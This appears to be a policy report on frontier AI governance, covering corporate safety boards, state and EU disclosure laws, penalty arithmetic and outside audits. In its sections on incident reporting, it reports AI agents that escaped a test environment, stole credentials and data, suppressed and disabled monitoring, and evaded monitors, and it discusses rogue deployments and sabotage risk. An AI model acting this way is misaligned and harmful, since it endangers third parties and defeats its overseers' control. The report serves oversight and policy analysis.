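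OpenAI gave up the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. Instead it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, and it kept the nonprofit in control. The two officials agreed not to object, on terms that OpenAI signed in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and that Delaware announced in similar form. These are the ones that matter most for stopping a decision:

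- The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the business does on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
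- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

A committee of OpenAI's directors can halt a release even if the model has passed the tests for the company's thresholds. This power is valuable mainly because a model can pass those tests and still look worrying in other ways. Anthropic's executives restricted Claude Mythos Preview although the company's policy didn't require it. At OpenAI, the committee could impose a restriction like that on the executives.

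The terms explicitly let the committee halt only releases. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it could presumably have demanded better safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but only if it had heard about the trouble in May. Its chair receives the same information as the board, but OpenAI's own leaders apparently didn't know what one of their teams had seen. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but that report could leave out whether the committee halted any models or even met. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the terms supply a name and a date but no number and no test of the stop.

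Critics of the restructuring focused on who the directors were. When the deal closed, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, argued that this overlap badly weakens the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, since the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Another critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. They also include a remedy that seems modest, yearly training to remind directors who sit on both boards where their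 duties lie.

Not for Private Gain, which had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Anthropic's officers, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the same tester would take a different route. Its Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version in force before the February 2026 rewrite, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, knows the technology very well, but he would have had a great deal to lose from a long delay. He is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders and holds about 242 million of its shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

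The board of directors comes next. It has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

Anthropic's most unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses much of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that this stock would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors over time.

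The arrangement became much clearer on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the document that a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company states that the Trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. But the trustees don't choose the whole of that majority on their own. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells an Associated Press story, breaks the seven seats down like this:

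| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | Stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

If the founders and the trustees disagreed about a release and every director sided with whoever had elected them, the vote would be three against three, and the seventh director would decide. The trustees cannot appoint or remove that director without the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. According to KSL, Anthropic is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on that committee. A director whom both sides accept might judge a dispute between them fairly, but might also be someone who has never challenged the founders.

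The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. If its own directors favoured a risky launch, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then try to stop it. This power could shape how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it's poorly suited to stopping a launch that is only days away. OpenAI's committee has a power better suited to that.

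### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic's founders will hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public investors can't outvote that share even if they all vote together.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees will get a special class of shares, Class E, which Anthropic describes on the filing's cover only as entitled to vote on "certain limited matters". How secure the trustees are depends largely on the majority needed to overrule them. If a bare majority of staff is enough, the trustees can't do much that the company dislikes, but they have considerable room to do so if it takes nine employees in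 ten.

Critics were already worried about this before the filing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details of the Trust and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Outsiders had to work from a few summaries, which led to some false alarms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised suspicions about a clause that lets the company and some large, long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust's rules. It then included a reassuring but unverified explanation from an independent person, who said the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke those rules. Publishing the full agreement would have answered the question.

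If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has put into its legal structure roughly what happened informally at OpenAI in November 2023, when an executive and the staff together defeated the board. There's a case for allowing this, since trustees can make mistakes and employees who work with the models may be better judges of the danger than five outsiders. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried about AI, so they might well side with the trustees. But the founders own shares too, and employees' livelihoods depend on the company. They would be most tempted to overrule the trustees when the trustees want to give up a lot of money for safety.

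The Trust will probably gain power over time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit of responsible AI, so they could defend a risky release as a reasonable balance of the three. OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to consider profit at all when they discuss safety, and would have to defend the release by the mission alone. But a mission of benefiting humanity can justify quite a lot, including the fast release of a model that helps to cure diseases. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly (*Anthropic promises to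 pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have simpler arrangements. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a clear majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's new share structure with theirs, but none of the three companies has a body like Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation above it.

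Google DeepMind's safety framework sends serious cases to internal councils. Like OpenAI's blocking evaluations, these councils can stop a product team but not the company's leaders. At Meta, directors could object to a release, but Zuckerberg could then replace them at the next election. His control also protects him from investors who want a model released early, so whether Meta waits depends on how cautious he is.

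### What twelve companies promise on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on each one, with quotations and reasons.

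Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent overall and 20 percent on risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks up on both.

The results on independent oversight were worse. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who don't report to the managers concerned check whether the company follows its own rules. Many frameworks state that the company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, but leave unclear who has the final word or a veto. For most of the industry, the written policies therefore don't answer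 the first question Rosenbacke and colleagues ask.

Companies could raise their governance scores to 75 percent by copying the best existing practice on every governance criterion. The same approach would yield only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do either well for AI.

The scores are based on company documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does, that they mostly assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring is partly subjective. A developer with an excellent internal audit team would score zero on that criterion if its framework didn't mention the team. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general are in a memorandum, not in its safety framework, so a study of frameworks could easily miss its strongest commitment. A company could also ignore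 or change a good policy.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Two months after the study gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, Anthropic withdrew that framework's best-known promise. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, people compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in this way.

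The February 2026 version dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

Anthropic argued in part that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes an automatic rule hard to apply. These are serious reasons, and a pledge the company no longer believed in might not have held under pressure anyway. Other people can plan better if they know that. Anthropic has since kept to this position. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, it will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

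Critics reply that a company binds itself in advance because it expects to hear good reasons for going ahead later. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the pledge anyway. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so if every company adopted the new condition, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measure their own risk against their competitors', and warned that this could similarly let standards slip across the industry.

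Anthropic's board could in principle have prevented the change, because the earlier policy required it to approve amendments after consulting the Trust. Presumably that happened, and the directors and trustees may have found the argument convincing. If so, the procedure worked as designed, and the pledge still lasted less than two and a half years. The policy didn't bind the company that wrote it, which was also true of OpenAI's rule on blocking evaluations.

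OpenAI would find it harder to drop its committee's power to halt a release. It has promised California in a memorandum that the committee will keep that power, so OpenAI can't remove it by publishing a new version of its own policy. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. The committee could still fail to use its power, and a future attorney general might not care enough to enforce the promise.

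## What must developers disclose, and does it let outsiders judge?

A developer can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but some of its published promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

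New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois passed its own version in July 2026, which adds yearly audits.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act states developers' duties briefly, and a Code of Practice spells them out. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

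### The duties compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Same | Any provider of such a model |
| Published | Framework; a report on each new model | Much as in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
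| Sent to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; a disclosure statement | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | Framework must cover it; summaries every three months | Much as in California | Covered mainly for models that reach the market |
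| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Much as in California | In public summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The "operations" are the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations so far, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

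A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Davis Polk says will administer the Act.

Both states started with tougher bills. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lowered its maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An analysis for the California Legislature reports that legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures.

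Developers now send summaries of those assessments in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The public therefore does not see most of what a developer must report about internal deployment. But the office now receives information about these risks four times a year, which no California authority had a right to before 2026.

California requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later check whether the redaction protected a real secret.

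### Rules, results, evidence and reasons

A developer can disclose four different things about a decision:

- A rule is what the company has promised to do if a model reaches a given level of danger.
- A result is what a test or assessment found.
- Evidence is the material someone else would need to check the result, such as the test tasks, the model's answers and the method of scoring.
- Reasons are the company's explanation of why the result justified its decision.

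SB 53 requires large developers to publish their rules in the framework and summaries of their results in the report on each model. They don't have to publish the underlying evidence. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days, but they don't have to explain why they released a model.

The EU's Code asks developers to disclose much more, but mainly to officials, and the public gets a summary at most. Before putting a model on the market, a developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how large the safety margin is, what would make that justification fail and how it reached its decision. The report also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so officials get some evidence as well as the company's reasoning.

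Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports many results and refers to a published rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy. But that policy didn't require Anthropic to restrict the model's release, so even with both documents, readers can't work out how good at hacking a model has to be before Anthropic withholds it.

The evidence is harder to get. Most readers can't use the model, so they can't repeat the tests and have to depend on the examples Anthropic chose to print. The security flaws that the model found are a partial exception. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and published the details, any competent engineer can confirm that it was real. Nobody can confirm Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low in this way, and readers have to take its word that the oversights it found late in the evaluation didn't change that conclusion.

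Anthropic's stated reason, the danger of the model's hacking ability, explains why it limited the release but not why it chose that particular limit. Test results also can't show whether anyone at Anthropic argued for a wider release or for none at all, or whether the company would have decided differently if a competitor had been about to launch a similar model. A review body would want to ask about both.

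The card still disclosed far more than SB 53 requires. A company could legally have omitted the footnote about its policy and the admission about oversights. The law probably does more to improve disclosure by the least open developers, and to stop others from disclosing less, than to improve the best reports.

A company also has some choice over which of its promises the law will enforce. According to Mondaq, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, designed to fit the three state laws. It still has its separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause, and SB 53's duty to justify changes arguably didn't apply. Anthropic explained the change anyway, but a less open company might put its cautious promises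 in the voluntary policy and only vague ones in the legal framework.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found it didn't meet the threshold. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
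- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

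OpenAI's agents stole data and credentials, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions. But breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and the state would also have had to find that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, took part in the attack, so OpenAI may have had to report it in Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope can become significant obstacles to legislation. In July, whether California had any right to a report depended on the definition of an incident.

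A duty to report the attack itself would have changed little. OpenAI went public a day after it discovered its role, while SB 53 would have allowed it 15 days, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. A report of the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May would have been much more valuable. On the same 15-day deadline, it would have reached the state by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A duty to report the access might also have forced the team to tell OpenAI's own leaders.

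In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the July attack, but it might well have missed the warning in May, because agents that only escape onto the internet haven't yet broken into anyone's systems. A better rule would also cover near misses, as aviation reporting does, though the state would then need staff who can pick out the few that matter.

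Even the authorities have had trouble getting answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that fifteen states had demanded information from OpenAI after the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September. When he sued in November, his office said OpenAI still hadn't answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with his office.

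Bonta's complaint also cites a finding that OpenAI reported in October. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts that agents the company was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to what SB 53's rule on deception covers. If OpenAI also filed an incident report with the state, the public can't read it because these reports are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries without naming companies.

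### What the Carnegie study recommends

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to put that approach into practice. The study describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use.

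The study finds that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented problems. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and the authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call the law a critical first step and say it should not be the last. They recommend that California:

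- strengthen the organisations and methods available for testing models and assessing developers' claims
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly

They also think that some early choices will shape the system for years, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials sort through incident reports. A vague framework is hard to violate, so a state that accepts one in the first year has little to enforce later.

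The July attack supports the recommendation on incidents, since California learned of it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Singer and colleagues' view that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims is more open to dispute. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

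Both descriptions are partly right. The state can investigate a claim it doubts, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check claims that seem fine. The events of 2026 support ARI's view, because Bonta's investigation began only after an attack had become public.

Since working on the study, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves. They may have made the authors gentler towards the law and the companies, though the call for more incident reporting doesn't obviously favour either.

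### When does a fine deter a false statement?

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by lying about a test result, perhaps because it could then launch a few weeks earlier. The lie comes to light only if somebody audits the statement and the audit detects the problem. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

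chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the lie × fine > gain.

A $1 million fine can never meet this condition. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would pay $1 million and keep $50 million. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is also too small.

For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. The expected fine exceeds the $50 million gain once the joint chance of being caught passes about 4.2 percent (50 ÷ 1,200).

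| Fine | Chance of audit | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Does it outweigh $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 100% | $1 million | No |
| $3 million | 100% | 100% | $3 million | No |
| $1.2 billion | 10% | 25% | $30 million | No |
| $1.2 billion | 20% | 25% | $60 million | Yes |

Regulators often impose less than the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of $300 million, a quarter of the maximum, the joint chance would have to be about 17 percent. The EU's fine can deter lies, but only with frequent or very good audits. In California, more audits alone wouldn't help, because the fine is too small to deter lies even if every one were detected.

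California's fine applies to each violation, so a court could add up several. But the developer would need more than 50 violations, all certain to be punished, before the total exceeded its gain. Bonta's suit relies on other laws, and *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, reaching $50 million would take 20,000 violations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still owe a great deal if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

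A developer that lies also risks a court order and damage to its reputation. Suppose getting caught would cost it $300 million in lost business, and a court would order changes to its testing that cost $200 million. With California's $1 million fine, the total is $501 million, and lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passes about 10 percent. So SB 53 could deter some lies despite its small fine, as long as customers and judges take those lies seriously.

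Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That alone wouldn't deter a calculating company, which would lose the $50 million if caught and keep it otherwise, but it would help if combined with another penalty.

The calculation applies only to deliberate lies. A developer with several defensible estimates, like METR's three for GPT-5.6 Sol, could mislead readers by publishing only the lowest. If the developer believed what it published, SB 53's good-faith exception could protect it. A larger fine wouldn't solve this, but requiring developers to publish all the estimates might.

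### Does disclosure do more harm than good?

If a developer discloses exactly how a model gets past a safeguard, criminals can try the same thing. But most of what a reviewer needs to know is less specific. The public can learn that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evades its monitors without learning how. All of these rules also let developers withhold dangerous details from the public. The company decides which details are dangerous, though, and readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. California requires developers to keep the full text, but this guards against abuse of that discretion only if somebody eventually asks for it.

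Trade secrets raise a similar problem, at least for details of how a company trains models. The EU's arrangement seems better here because the AI Office receives the unredacted framework. In California, a developer can redact the framework it publishes, and the complete version may never leave the company.

The most serious complaint is about paperwork. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog post about the proposals that followed the July attack, argues that they address organisational process and market access, although bad engineering caused the attack. OpenAI had turned off safety systems and relied on a flawed test environment. The post also warns that duties such as audits and embedded evaluators favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

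The point about small companies is weaker against SB 53 and RAISE, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The point about engineering is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI could have published an excellent framework and still run the same test in the same faulty environment. Legislators could instead write detailed technical rules, but the technology changes quickly and those rules might soon be obsolete. For this reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency.

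However, a disclosure duty can cover engineering without dictating it. It could require a developer to record, before a dangerous test, which safeguards are off, how it has cut the test environment off from the internet, and who has tried to break out of it. The record might be two pages long and could go to an authority in confidence. Under such a duty, OpenAI's staff would have had to write down in early July that they were relying on isolation to contain agents that had already reached the internet in May, or they would have found out that they didn't know this.

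## How much are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

Outside evaluators who want to check a developer's claims need access that the company normally doesn't give outsiders. Depending on the claim, they may need a version of the model without its safeguards, the records of a training run, or a private interview with an engineer. They also need the company's permission to publish what they find. Developers have mostly settled the terms of access and publication in private agreements, and those terms changed a good deal between the summer of 2025 and November 2026.

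### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. At the lowest level, auditors test a model through an interface and mostly take the company's word for the rest. At the highest, they assume that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time | What auditors see | Example of a conclusion they could support | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
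|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; a few private documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across several teams | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems in systems they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
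| 3, high | Years | Every model in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | No training run above an agreed size went unreported | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

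The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest is tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing. Access and technique are harder problems than cost. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

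Auditors at the first two levels can catch carelessness, but they will probably miss deliberate fraud. They can also wrongly generalize from what they examined to the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well protected but miss an internal research model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Even an excellent audit of OpenAI's public products in June could have missed everything that led to the July attack.

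Findings also go out of date. If a company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit, the auditors' conclusion may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits, so there is reason to be a bit sceptical of the recommendations. The scale itself, though, mostly lists what auditors at each level can't know, which does little to promote their services.

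METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, was roughly at level 1. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI's answers and also trust it not to abuse its approval power over the post.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model taking harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low and asked METR to check the argument. Anthropic shared a draft on 20 August, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later.

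METR received the report without redactions, a draft of a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, because such penalties could teach the model to hide that reasoning.

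Anthropic first answered that the amount of training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff had apparently made a mistake rather than hidden anything. This is probably the best evidence so far that an outside reviewer can improve a risk report.

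METR was less successful at checking Anthropic's answers against what employees knew. It wanted to interview people who hadn't seen the official responses. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees in private, but METR completed only one interview before it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview offers little reassurance beyond that employee's part of the company. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

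Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR considered three main questions:

- Did the redacted material fit the reasons Anthropic gave, which were preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any of them hide something that mattered to METR's disagreements with the report?

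METR thought the redactions were reasonable. The ones that affected its assessment concerned the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR on both subjects. Readers still can't see the numbers, but they know that METR has looked at them.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that a clean chain of thought proves less than Anthropic claimed, because a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without spelling it out. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than the difference between the totals.

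A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. That understanding wasn't really tested, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 while Anthropic was still changing it. In March METR published separate reviews of a February version and a March version, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

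### Four companies in one assessment

When a company asks for a review of its own report, it has already chosen the claims to put forward. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The procedure had five steps:

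1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and private information on how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report, which no company had the right to approve.
5. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

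METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. Because METR assessed the companies rather than a particular new model, it could repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release schedules. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

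METR acknowledged that a company could leave without any announcement at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen four companies and had no way of knowing about the others. METR also acknowledged that it mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies.

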